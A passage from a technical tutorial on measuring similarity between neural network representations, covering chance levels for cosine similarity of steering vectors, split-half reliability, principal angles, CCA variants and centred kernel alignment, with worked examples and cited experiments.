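All four overlaps are far above chance by the isotropic standard, but only the last is clearly unusual by the other. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that any cosine beyond 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations for random directions in their models. With a participation ratio of 50, a cosine of 0.05 would be only about a third of a standard deviation. A cosine above the isotropic level therefore shows that two vectors are not arbitrary directions in the space, but not that they are more alike than any two changes in the same model would be.

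*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much the chance level of cosine similarity depends on which random directions are used, for a single steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The vector's cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014 with isotropic directions and 0.338 with random directions inside the top eight principal components of the activations. The second figure is close to 1/√8 ≈ 0.354, the value for a vector lying wholly inside those eight dimensions, so nearly all of the steering vector must lie there.

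Randomly flipping the sign of each pair's change before averaging does not produce unrelated directions, so it is a poor way to estimate a chance level. In the same experiment, the flipped vectors' cosines with the original had a standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter were above 0.5. This happens because a flipped change still lies along the same line. If all the changes agreed perfectly, every flipped average would have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1 with the original vector. Luo and colleagues show that this spread depends on how much of each change lies along the mean, and that more pairs do not reduce it. Sign flipping can still support a valid significance test.

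These levels are all wrong when two changes share a baseline. Suppose the mean activations for anger, surprise and neutral speech each differ from the overall mean by a distance L, in three directions at right angles to each other. Subtracting neutral from the other two gives vectors of length √2 L with an inner product of L², so their cosine is 0.5 even though the anger and surprise directions are at right angles. Using separate neutral recordings for each emotion would remove the shared noise but not this overlap, because both changes would still be measured from the same underlying neutral mean.

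### Split-half reliability

A mean-difference vector is an estimate, and noise in it lowers its cosine with other vectors. Two changes with the same true direction can therefore have a measured cosine well below 1. Split-half reliability measures this noise by taking the cosine between vectors computed separately from two halves of the data.

Suppose each half yields the true vector plus noise that is unrelated to anything else, as is roughly the case in high dimensions.

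1. Two independent estimates of v have an inner product of about ‖v‖², because the noise contributes nothing on average.
2. Each has a squared length of ‖v‖² plus the squared length of its noise, ‖e‖². Their cosine is r_v = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²), which is the reliability of v.
3. Estimates of v and of another vector w have an inner product of about v·w, so their cosine is the true cosine multiplied by √(r_v r_w).

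Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_v r_w) corrects for the noise. The estimates of v and w used in the observed cosine must also come from different halves of the data, since otherwise they could share noise.

Kuli built directions for four emotions in Moshi from recordings by ten speakers, with 800 clips per emotion, by subtracting the mean activation for neutral speech. It then built each direction from five speakers and compared it with the directions from the other five. At layer 24, the anger directions from the two groups had a cosine of 0.65, while anger from one group and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60. Anger and surprise were therefore almost as similar as two estimates of anger, although the 0.60 alone might suggest two related but clearly different directions.

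For each of the three high-arousal emotions (anger, happiness and surprise), the cosine between its own directions in the two halves of the speakers is 0.01 to 0.05 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. Surprise's cosine with itself must therefore lie between 0.61 and 0.65. The corrected cosine between anger and surprise is then between 0.60 / √(0.65 × 0.65) = 0.92 and 0.60 / √(0.65 × 0.61) = 0.95. The two directions are nearly the same, although part of the overlap may come from the neutral baseline they share. Sadness is more distinct, since its cosine with itself is 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. The corrected values are rough because each half has only five speakers, and noisy reliabilities can push a corrected cosine above 1.

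How the data are split matters as much as the correction. Kuli first built both directions from all ten speakers. The cosines between different emotions were about a third lower when the two directions came from different speakers, and Kuli attributes the drop to speaker identity. That is probably an overestimate, because each direction was then built from five speakers instead of ten and was noisier. A random split of the clips would have put the same speakers in both halves and hidden the problem.

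Comparing a subset with the full dataset is a more lenient check. Braun found that, on most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. Because those 150 pairs are among the 500, the expected similarity would be √(150/500) ≈ 0.55 even if the data were pure noise.

A model can distinguish two concepts even when their mean directions have a high cosine similarity. In Moshi, a linear probe separated anger from surprise with 88% accuracy at layer 24, compared with 50% for guessing. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.93 each still have a component of length 0.37 perpendicular to the other, and individual activations may differ in ways that the means do not capture.

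### Whether cosine predicts an effect

The best evidence that cosine similarity predicts behaviour comes from comparing activation changes within a single dataset. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and measured steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the target answer grows as the multiplier on the steering vector increases. In datasets where individual activation changes had higher cosine similarity to their mean, steerability was higher and steering pushed fewer answers away from the target.

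Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. The correlation between agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean vector divided by the variance within the two groups, predicted steerability about as well or slightly better. In artificial activations they built around a known direction, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the mean vector matched that direction. This suggests that high agreement predicts steerability because it indicates that averaging has found the right direction.

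Part of the correlation between agreement and steerability may come from adding a longer vector. Braun adds the mean vector without rescaling it, and when the individual changes have equal length, doubling their agreement doubles the length of the mean. The more steerable datasets also had longer individual changes. A fair test would give all the steering vectors the same length.

Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. When Braun put opposite instructions in front of the two prompts of each pair, vectors from only 10 pairs nearly matched the full vector, probably because the repeated instructions added the same change to every pair. These vectors did not steer better on average than those from the other ways of writing the prompts. Across all seven ways, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 and performed similarly.

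How closely a direction must match a steering vector to have the same effect is a separate matter. Luo and colleagues added 960 random directions to Qwen3-14B, scaling each so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They compared the effects with that of the original vector:

| Cosine with the steering vector | Share of its effect |
| --- | --- |
| −0.88 | −80% |
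| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect rises with cosine but is far from proportional to it. A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 produced most of the effect, and even orthogonal directions had some effect. In this setting, a steering vector that beats random directions may not be the only direction that works. The experiment covers one behaviour in one layer of one model, and its table pools three kinds of random direction that differ in more than their cosine.

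Overlap between vectors for different concepts can predict confusion between them. When Kuli steered Moshi toward anger, an emotion classifier gave the speech an average score of 0.33 for happiness and 0.18 for anger. Steering toward surprise also produced more happiness than surprise, while steering toward sadness, the only emotion with a clearly separate direction, produced sadness. Overlap does not fully explain these results, because Moshi has trouble producing anger even without steering. When it re-rendered real angry recordings, they kept only 40% of their anger score.

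Zeng and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a text vector and an image vector predicts how well one can replace the other. The rank correlation was 0.38 across three models, but ranged from −0.27 to 0.76 when the data were split by model and direction of transfer, with 21 points in each group. They measured transfer as the transferred vector's success divided by that of the native vector, the one derived from the medium being tested. This ratio is unreliable when the native vector works badly. Using the transferred vector's success alone changed the −0.27 to 0.42. Cosine has some predictive value here, but not enough to replace a test of the transfer itself. For example, the cosine for the concept of size in UniAR's middle layers was −0.02, yet the text vector achieved 73% of the image vector's success on images.

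A low cosine is even weaker evidence that two vectors do different things. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors by gradient descent to make a model treat an unfamiliar codename as a particular mathematical function. Vectors trained with different random seeds had low cosines with one another. They also had low cosines with the obvious steering vector, the activations for the function's real name minus those for the codename, even though that vector also steers well in early layers.

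Nguyen and colleagues steered models to acknowledge hints in their written reasoning and found that the cosine similarity between steering vectors did not always match their effects. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors from gradient descent had cosines within 0.04 of zero with mean-difference vectors on one question set. On another set, where steering worked best, all four ways of building a vector raised the rate of acknowledgement by 24 to 28 percentage points. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had little or no effect. Two vectors can be similar because they share a feature of the prompts that doesn't influence the behaviour.

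### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Values along orthogonal directions can be correlated across inputs, so the directions are not necessarily independent. In the running example, the axes for units 1 and 2 are orthogonal, but their centred values, (1, −1, 0) and (−2, 0, 2), have a correlation of −0.5.

Orthogonal directions can affect each other through normalisation. Let u and v be orthogonal directions of length 1, and let an activation be h = 3u + 4v. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6u + 0.8v. Removing u before normalising leaves 4v, which normalises to v. The coefficient of v rises from 0.8 to 1, even though the removal did not change the v component of h. RMSNorm has the same effect, apart from a constant factor, so every later layer that reads the residual stream receives v at 1.25 times its former strength. If removing u changes the model's behaviour, the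 stronger v may be the cause.

This side effect depends on how much of the activation's length lies along u. Removing a component whose length is a fraction f of the activation's length multiplies every other component by 1/√(1 − f²), an increase of 25% for f = 0.6 but only 0.5% for f = 0.1. Adding an orthogonal vector 0.30 times as long as the activation instead shrinks every other component by about 4%.

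## Distance between subspaces

Subspace distance compares all the main directions of two sets of activations, such as those for chemistry prompts and law prompts, whereas cosine similarity compares only two directions.

### Principal angles

The computation has four steps.

1. Centre each set of activations on its own mean and choose a subspace for it, usually the span of its top k principal components.
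2. Collect k orthonormal vectors (length 1 and at right angles to one another) that span one subspace as the columns of a matrix U, and do the same for the other subspace to get V. Principal components are already orthonormal. For any other set of spanning vectors, a QR decomposition produces such a basis.
3. Compute the singular values of UᵀV, the k by k table of cosines between the two sets of basis vectors.
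4. Read the singular values, which lie between 0 and 1, as the cosines of the principal angles θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θ_k.

*Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (Qian, Expert and colleagues, 2019) describes this combination of QR and singular values as numerically stable. The singular values of UᵀV do not depend on the choice of basis inside each subspace, but its individual entries do, so the entries mean little on their own.

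Take two planes in three dimensions that share a line and tilt away from each other by 60 degrees. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span one, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.866) span the other. Then UᵀV has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees (1.047 radians). Four common summaries of the angles give:

| Summary | Formula | Value for the two planes |
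| --- | --- | --- |
| Geodesic distance | √(Σ θᵢ²), in radians | 1.047 |
| Chordal distance | √(Σ sin² θᵢ) | 0.866 |
| Largest angle | θ_k | 60 degrees |
| Mean squared cosine | (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ | 0.625 |

Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that turns one subspace into the other. Mean squared cosine is a similarity, so higher means closer. It is the average squared length of a random unit vector from one subspace after projection onto the other. The squared chordal distance equals k(1 − mean squared cosine), here 2 × 0.375 = 0.75, so for a fixed k each determines the other.

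Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, show that if a distance between subspaces of equal dimension stays the same when both are rotated together, it must be a function of the principal angles. The list of angles therefore completely describes the subspaces' relative position, which a single number does not. Huang, Qiu and Calderbank (2015), in *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification*, give two pairs of planes in four dimensions, one with angles of 0 and 90 degrees and the other with two angles of 45. Both pairs have a chordal distance of 1. Huang and colleagues then drew noisy points from each pair and tried to tell which plane each point came from. With little noise, errors fell faster for the 45-degree pair because the planes in the other pair share a line, but with a lot of noise the difference almost disappeared.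 A report should plot all k angles, which takes almost no extra work.

It should also give the formula, because "chordal distance" has several definitions. *Grassmannian Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses √2 × √(Σ sin²(θᵢ/2)), which gives 0.707 for the two planes above. *Data-Adaptive Grassmann Manifold Representations for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment* (Wang, Cottrell and Wei, 2026) uses both the formula in the table and that formula multiplied by √2, which would give 1.225.

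### Unit space and input space

A representation matrix with n rows and d columns has two different subspaces. Its rows are points in a space with one axis per unit, and the principal components of the activations are directions in that space. Two sets of activations can be compared in this space only if they share coordinates, but their inputs can differ in content and number.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents a unit as the vector of its n responses to a dataset, and a layer as the subspace that its units' vectors span. These vectors are the columns of the activation matrix, and they lie in a space with one axis per input. In the running example, there are three inputs, so the centred columns (1, −1, 0) and (−2, 0, 2) span a plane in a three-dimensional space. Two networks can be compared in this space without matching their units, even if their widths differ, provided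 that both received the same inputs in the same order.

A small distance in unit space means that two sets of activations vary along the same directions of the model. A small distance in input space means that linear combinations of one layer's units can reproduce the other layer's responses. Rotating one network's activations can completely change its unit-space subspace but does not change its input-space subspace.

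Centring each set of activations on its own mean removes any difference between the means. Two groups of prompts whose activations vary along the same directions therefore have a subspace distance of zero in unit space, however far apart their means are.

### CCA and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares input-space subspaces, although its usual definition does not mention them. CCA finds a weighted sum of each layer's units such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until the narrower layer has no directions left. The correlation between two centred columns is the cosine of the angle between them, so the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces. Kornblith and colleagues compute them as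 the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, where Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the columns of the two centred matrices.

The two usual summaries are the mean canonical correlation and the mean squared canonical correlation. The second is the same as the mean squared cosine, and Klabunde and colleagues also list it as Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination.

An invertible linear map of a layer's units doesn't change the column span of its activation matrix, so every canonical correlation stays the same. This invariance made CCA attractive for comparing separately trained networks. However, CCA ignores how much each direction varies. Suppose two layers of 100 units match exactly along ten directions that carry 99% of the variance, and the other 90 directions contain unrelated noise of equal size. Distances between inputs are almost the same in both layers, but with many inputs the mean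 canonical correlation is about 10/100 = 0.10.

SVCCA (Raghu et al.) deals with this by discarding low-variance directions. It keeps the top principal components of each layer needed to explain 99% of the variance, then applies CCA and averages the correlations. In the example, it would keep the ten shared directions and give a score of 1. But a threshold of 99.9% would also keep 81 of the 90 noise directions, and the score would fall to 10/91 ≈ 0.11.

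There is decent evidence that a layer doesn't need most of its directions. Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, found the directions that a 512-unit fully connected layer shared across the two, and projected the layer onto the top 25. Accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. Matching that accuracy by keeping random units, or the most active ones, required far more dimensions. This supports dropping noisy directions in general, but not any particular threshold. Kornblith and colleagues could not find a threshold at which SVCCA matched corresponding layers of separately trained convolutional networks.

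Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives the noisy ones less weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that had stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones soon became uncorrelated with their earlier versions, which suggests that the latter were mostly noise. PWCCA therefore replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

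PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, hᵢ is the corresponding weighted sum of the first layer's units, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column for unit j of that layer. A direction gets more weight if many units respond along it.

In a synthetic test with known shared and unshared directions, Morcos and colleagues added noise dimensions and compared how the measures changed. The plain mean of the CCA correlations fell sharply, PWCCA barely changed, and SVCCA's change was between the two. In their later layers, networks trained on real labels were more similar to each other than networks trained on shuffled labels were. Without PWCCA's weighting, CCA still showed this difference, but it did not show the increase in similarity over the last two layers.

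PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. The weights also depend on absolute inner products with individual units, so rotating that layer can change the score too. In the 100-unit example, PWCCA gives about 0.77 if each canonical direction lies along a single unit, but about 0.53 if the ten shared directions mix ten of the units at random and the noise directions mix the other 90. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes the dependence on rotation. PWCCA then becomes the share of variance in the layer supplying the weights that a linear regression on the other layer explains, which is 0.99 in the example. This measure is still asymmetric, but the asymmetry has a clear meaning, since one layer may predict the other better than the other way round.

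### Layers as wide as the dataset

CCA cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when each layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for every measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps. Let X and Y be representation matrices with n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per unit, where p ≥ n and the rows of each matrix are linearly independent (full rank). Let Z be a third representation of the same inputs, and let s be a measure for which s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) whenever A is invertible. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

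1. X has n independent rows in a p-dimensional space. Add p − n further rows, independent of these and of each other, to get a square invertible matrix X′. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. A product of invertible matrices is invertible, so A is one of the maps that s ignores.
3. By construction X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
4. Therefore s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

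The score is the same for X and Y, although they are unrelated. X could come from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. The columns of each matrix span the whole input space, so the two subspaces are identical.

With centring, the problem arises with one fewer unit, because every centred column sums to zero and so lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. In the running example, which has three inputs, the two centred columns already span the whole plane of vectors that sum to zero. Any other two-unit layer with independent centred columns spans the same plane, so both canonical correlations are 1 whatever network it comes from. For two layers of 4,096 units, CCA gives no information unless there are more than 4,097 inputs. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are examples in the training set.

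The theorem also applies to measures outside the CCA family. The training accuracy of a linear probe with no penalty on large weights is also invariant to invertible maps, and once a full-rank layer has as many units as inputs, such a probe fits any labels perfectly. The theorem does not apply to measures that are invariant only to rotation and uniform rescaling, because the matrix A in the proof is generally neither a rotation nor a uniform rescaling.

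### Choosing the dimension

In unit space, the result depends heavily on k, the number of principal components kept. Suppose two sets of activations in a 100-unit layer share their top two principal components, but the next eight components of one are orthogonal to the next eight of the other. The mean squared cosine is 1 for k = 2 and 0.2 for k = 10. It is 1 again for k = 100, because both subspaces fill the layer. All three values are correct, but a conclusion based on only one of them depends on the choice of k.

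Researchers often choose k so that the subspace explains a set share of the variance, as in SVCCA. Wang, Cottrell and Wei do this for gene-expression data, taking the smallest candidate dimension whose average share passes a threshold. This adapts k to the data, but if one coordinate has 95% of the variance, a 90% threshold keeps only that coordinate. Plotting the mean squared cosine against k avoids having to choose a single value.

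The top-k subspace can also be unstable for a particular k. Suppose the covariance matrix of the activations has eigenvalues 5, 1.01 and 1.00, and we keep the top two components. A slightly different sample of inputs might raise the variance along the third direction by 0.02, which is 0.3% of the total. The third direction then has more variance than the second, so the new top-two subspace is spanned by the first and third directions. The principal angles between the old and new subspaces are 0 and 90 degrees, although the activations have barely changed.

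The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far this can go. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a version that depends only on the gap between the true eigenvalues. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it for the largest principal angle:

sin θ_k ≤ 2‖error‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1})

where the error is the difference between the estimated and true covariance matrices, and its size is its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms. For k = 2 the bound is 2 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 4, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1. For k = 1 the gap is 3.99 and the bound is 0.01, so the top direction can move by at most 0.6 degrees.

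Yu and colleagues give a case where an error only slightly larger than half the gap turns the whole subspace by 90 degrees, so the bound is not as pessimistic as it may look. In simulations, Wang, Cottrell and Wei added noise to data with three different gaps and measured how far a three-dimensional subspace moved. The three curves looked similar after the noise level was divided by the gap.

It is therefore best to cut where the eigenvalues fall sharply. If they decline smoothly, there is no such place, and more data helps only slowly. In the example, guaranteeing an angle below 30 degrees for k = 2 requires an error below 0.0025. For Gaussian data, the estimated covariance between two directions of variance 1 has a standard error of about 1/√n, so estimating this entry alone that accurately would take about 160,000 inputs. A simpler check is to split the dataset in half and measure the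 distance between the two halves' subspaces, which shows how much of any other distance is noise.

Much of this instability arises because principal angles weight every direction in the subspace equally. The first component in the example has five times the variance of the second, yet a 90-degree change in either would lower the mean squared cosine by 0.5. Equal weighting has one advantage over cosine similarity between activations, which a dominant coordinate can almost entirely determine, because that coordinate takes up only one of the k dimensions here. When small directions should count for little, a better summary is the variance in one set that the other set's subspace captures, divided by the variance that the first set's own top-k subspace captures. After the second and third directions swap, this ratio is (5 + 1.00) / (5 + 1.01) = 0.998, while the mean squared cosine is 0.5.

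### Subspaces of different dimensions

A variance threshold will usually give two datasets subspaces of different dimensions. If the dimensions are k < l, there are only k principal angles, so defining a distance requires a convention for the remaining l − k directions of the larger subspace.

For subspaces of dimensions k < l, Ye and Lim's main proposal is to use only the k available principal angles. They prove that the distance from the smaller subspace to the nearest k-dimensional subspace inside the larger one equals the distance from the larger one to the nearest l-dimensional subspace that contains the smaller. The usual formulas, summed over the k angles, give this common value. The distance is zero whenever one subspace contains the other, so it violates the triangle inequality. For example, a plane and a line outside it are both at distance zero from the three-dimensional space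 that contains them, but not from each other.

Their alternative sets each missing angle to 90 degrees, which makes the chordal distance √(l − k + Σ sin² θᵢ). This is a proper metric, but the difference in dimension can account for most of the distance. A ten-dimensional subspace inside a fifty-dimensional one is at distance 0 under the first convention and √40 ≈ 6.3 under the second.

Mandolesi (2023) argues in *Asymmetric Geometry of Total Grassmannians* that distances between subspaces of different dimensions should be asymmetric, to reflect which subspace contains which. The mean squared cosine has a simple asymmetric version. Dividing Σ cos² θᵢ by k gives the share of the smaller subspace that lies in the larger, and dividing by l gives the reverse. For the ten-dimensional subspace inside the fifty-dimensional one, these are 1 and 0.2. Reporting both numbers is the safest choice, because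 it would be hard to read the pair as either "identical" or "unrelated".

Containment is trivial when a subspace fills the whole space, because that subspace is at distance zero from everything inside it. Qian and colleagues therefore exclude this case from their definition. Activations from more than d inputs nearly always have some variance in all d directions, so without a cut at k, the span of the raw activations is usually the entire unit space. The width theorem describes the reverse case, in which too many units fill the input space.

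### What random subspaces score

For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected mean squared cosine is k/d. A random unit vector has an average squared coordinate of 1/d along each axis, so projecting it onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace preserves an average of k/d of its squared length. For k = 64 and d = 4,096, the expected value is about 0.016.

The largest cosine is much higher, because it comes from the best-matching pair of directions in the two subspaces. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, give the limit for the squares of the largest canonical correlations between independent Gaussian variables. The columns of a Gaussian matrix span a random subspace, so the same limit applies here. For two subspaces of equal dimension it simplifies to 4c(1 − c), where c = k/d. With c = 1/64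 this is 0.0615, so the largest cosine between two random 64-dimensional subspaces is about 0.25 by chance, even though a cosine that high between two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would be 16 standard deviations from zero.

For d = 4,096, the chance levels are approximately:

| Dimension k | Mean squared cosine | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 83 degrees |
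| 64 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 76 degrees |
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.48 | 61 degrees |
| 1,024 | 0.250 | 0.87 | 30 degrees |

Above k = 2,048 the two subspaces must share at least one direction, because together they have more dimensions than the space does.

These levels assume that all directions in the layer are equally likely, which is too lenient, as it is for activation changes. If both sets of activations vary only within the same 200 dimensions, random 64-dimensional subspaces of those 200 have a mean squared cosine of 0.32 and a largest cosine of about 0.93. A mean squared cosine of 0.3 would then be no evidence that chemistry and law prompts share anything beyond what all prompts share.

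For CCA, the number of inputs n takes the place of d, and the number of units takes the place of k. Two unrelated Gaussian layers of 4,096 units, compared on 20,000 inputs, have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.20 and a largest canonical correlation of about 0.81. Small true correlations can't be detected against this noise. Bao and colleagues simulated 500 variables against 1,000 on 5,000 observations, where chance alone gives a largest correlation of 0.71. A true correlation of 0.40 was indistinguishable from chance, and one of 0.71 was measured as about 0.81. For Gaussian data, their formula can be inverted to recover the true value of any correlation above the detection threshold, about 0.41 here.

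## Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed using centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare neural networks in 2019, and its linear version has since become one of the most popular methods for doing so. Unlike CCA, CKA weights directions by their variance and can still distinguish between layers that have more neurons than the dataset has inputs. However, its scores are too high when there are few inputs.

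### From two Gram matrices to one number

Suppose a second network has a one-unit layer whose activations for inputs A, B and C are 4, 1 and 1. Comparing this layer with the two-unit layer of the running example takes four steps.

1. Centre each column. The rows of the two-unit layer X become (1, −2), (−1, 0) and (0, 2), as before. The one-unit layer Y becomes 2, −1 and −1.
2. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. K is the table given earlier. L has 4, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, −2 between A and each of the others, and 1 between B and C.
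3. Multiply matching entries of K and L and add the products. The diagonal gives 20 + 1 + 4 and the other entries give 2 × (2 + 8 + 0), for a total of 45.
4. Divide by the lengths of K and L, treating each matrix as one long vector. The lengths are √76 ≈ 8.72 and 6, so CKA = 45 / 52.3 = 0.86.

The total in step 3, divided by (n − 1)², is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. In this example, HSIC is 45 / 4 = 11.25. HSIC grows with the size of the activations. Step 4 removes this dependence, and the factor (n − 1)² cancels, giving a result that always lies between 0 and 1.

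There is a shortcut. The total in step 3 also equals the sum of squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y:

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, Y has inner products of 3 and −6 with the two columns of X, and 9 + 36 = 45. Linear CKA is therefore

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For 100,000 inputs and 4,096 units, a Gram matrix has 10 billion entries, while XᵀX has 17 million. The first formula takes less computation when there are more units than inputs.

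When both layers have one unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. Kornblith and colleagues point out that for wider layers it equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in 1976 to extend squared correlation to tables with several columns. So a CKA of 0.25 is comparable to a correlation of 0.5.

### How variance sets the weights

CKA can also be written in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the inputs' scores on the i-th component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be that component's variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

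CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

The mean squared canonical correlation sums the same terms (uᵢ · vⱼ)² without weights and divides by the number of units in the narrower layer. In this sense, CKA is a form of CCA weighted by variance.

The weights make a large difference. For example, two layers might each have one component with half of the variance and 50 components with 1% each. If the layers share only the large component and the rest are unrelated, CKA is 0.98 and the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.02. If they share the 50 small components but not the large one, the two scores swap. CKA multiplies the variances of matching components, so a shared component with 50 times the variance of another counts 2,500 times as much. CKA can therefore stay high after many small components are deleted, even when they carry information that a probe could use.

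### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had long compared brains and models with a similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, they tabulate the distance between its responses to every pair of inputs, then measure how well the two tables agree. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

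For squared Euclidean distances, the proof takes only a few lines. It starts from the earlier formula for distances in terms of the Gram matrix:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Centring the table subtracts the mean of each row and each column. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant along column j, leaving −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor −2 cancels when we take the cosine between two such tables, so the cosine is exactly linear CKA.

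Without centring, RSA scores are too high. For example, the centred responses (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are uncorrelated, so their CKA is 0. Their squared pairwise distances are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), which have a cosine of 1/3. Distances are never negative, so the cosine between two sets of them is always positive. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, notes that the uncentred score for three points in a plane is never below 1/3.

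The equivalence is not exact for the many RSA studies that use correlation distances or compare ranks, but the results can still be close in practice. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well each measure separates 35 vision models into families that differ in architecture or training method. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average within families, then dividing by the typical standard deviation. RSA with correlation distances scored 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91, the two best results they highlight.

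### The Gaussian kernel

Linear CKA uses inner products to measure how similar two inputs are. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a different similarity function, or kernel. The usual alternative is the Gaussian (or RBF) kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The rest of the computation is the same as for linear CKA, except that the centring applies to the rows and columns of the kernel matrix instead of the activations. With the Gaussian kernel, HSIC can detect any statistical dependence between two layers, whereas the linear version detects only linear correlations.

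The bandwidth σ determines which distances matter. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling all the activations does not change the score. With σ at 0.4 times the median, two inputs half the median distance apart have a kernel value of 0.46, and two at the median distance have 0.04. Close pairs therefore influence the score far more than distant pairs. With a very large σ, the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ², and centring turns this into linear CKA, by the argument about RSA.

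A very small σ causes a different problem. When σ is 0.2 times the median distance, a pair of inputs at the median distance has a kernel value of about 0.000004. In high dimensions most pairs may be near the median distance, which would make the kernel matrix close to the identity, with each input similar only to itself. Any two layers whose kernel matrices are close to the identity have a CKA close to 1, whatever they represent. Researchers who use a narrow kernel should check the kernel matrix first.

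Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work uses linear kernels. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that linear CKA and nearest-neighbour measures rank models differently, and gives BLOOM-560M as its example.

### The layer-matching test

Much of CKA's popularity comes from one test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 photographs, from different random initialisations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Under a good measure, that should be the layer at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

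They ran the same test on ten transformer encoders with 12 sublayers each, trained to translate English into German. The second column of results is for activations taken after the residual addition, which corresponds to the residual stream:

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers, after residual addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 × median | 99.1% | 98.1% |
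| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 × median | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 90.9% |

On convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost perfect, while the CCA variants were near or below chance. Unnormalised HSIC scored only 22.2%, so the division in step 4 is essential.

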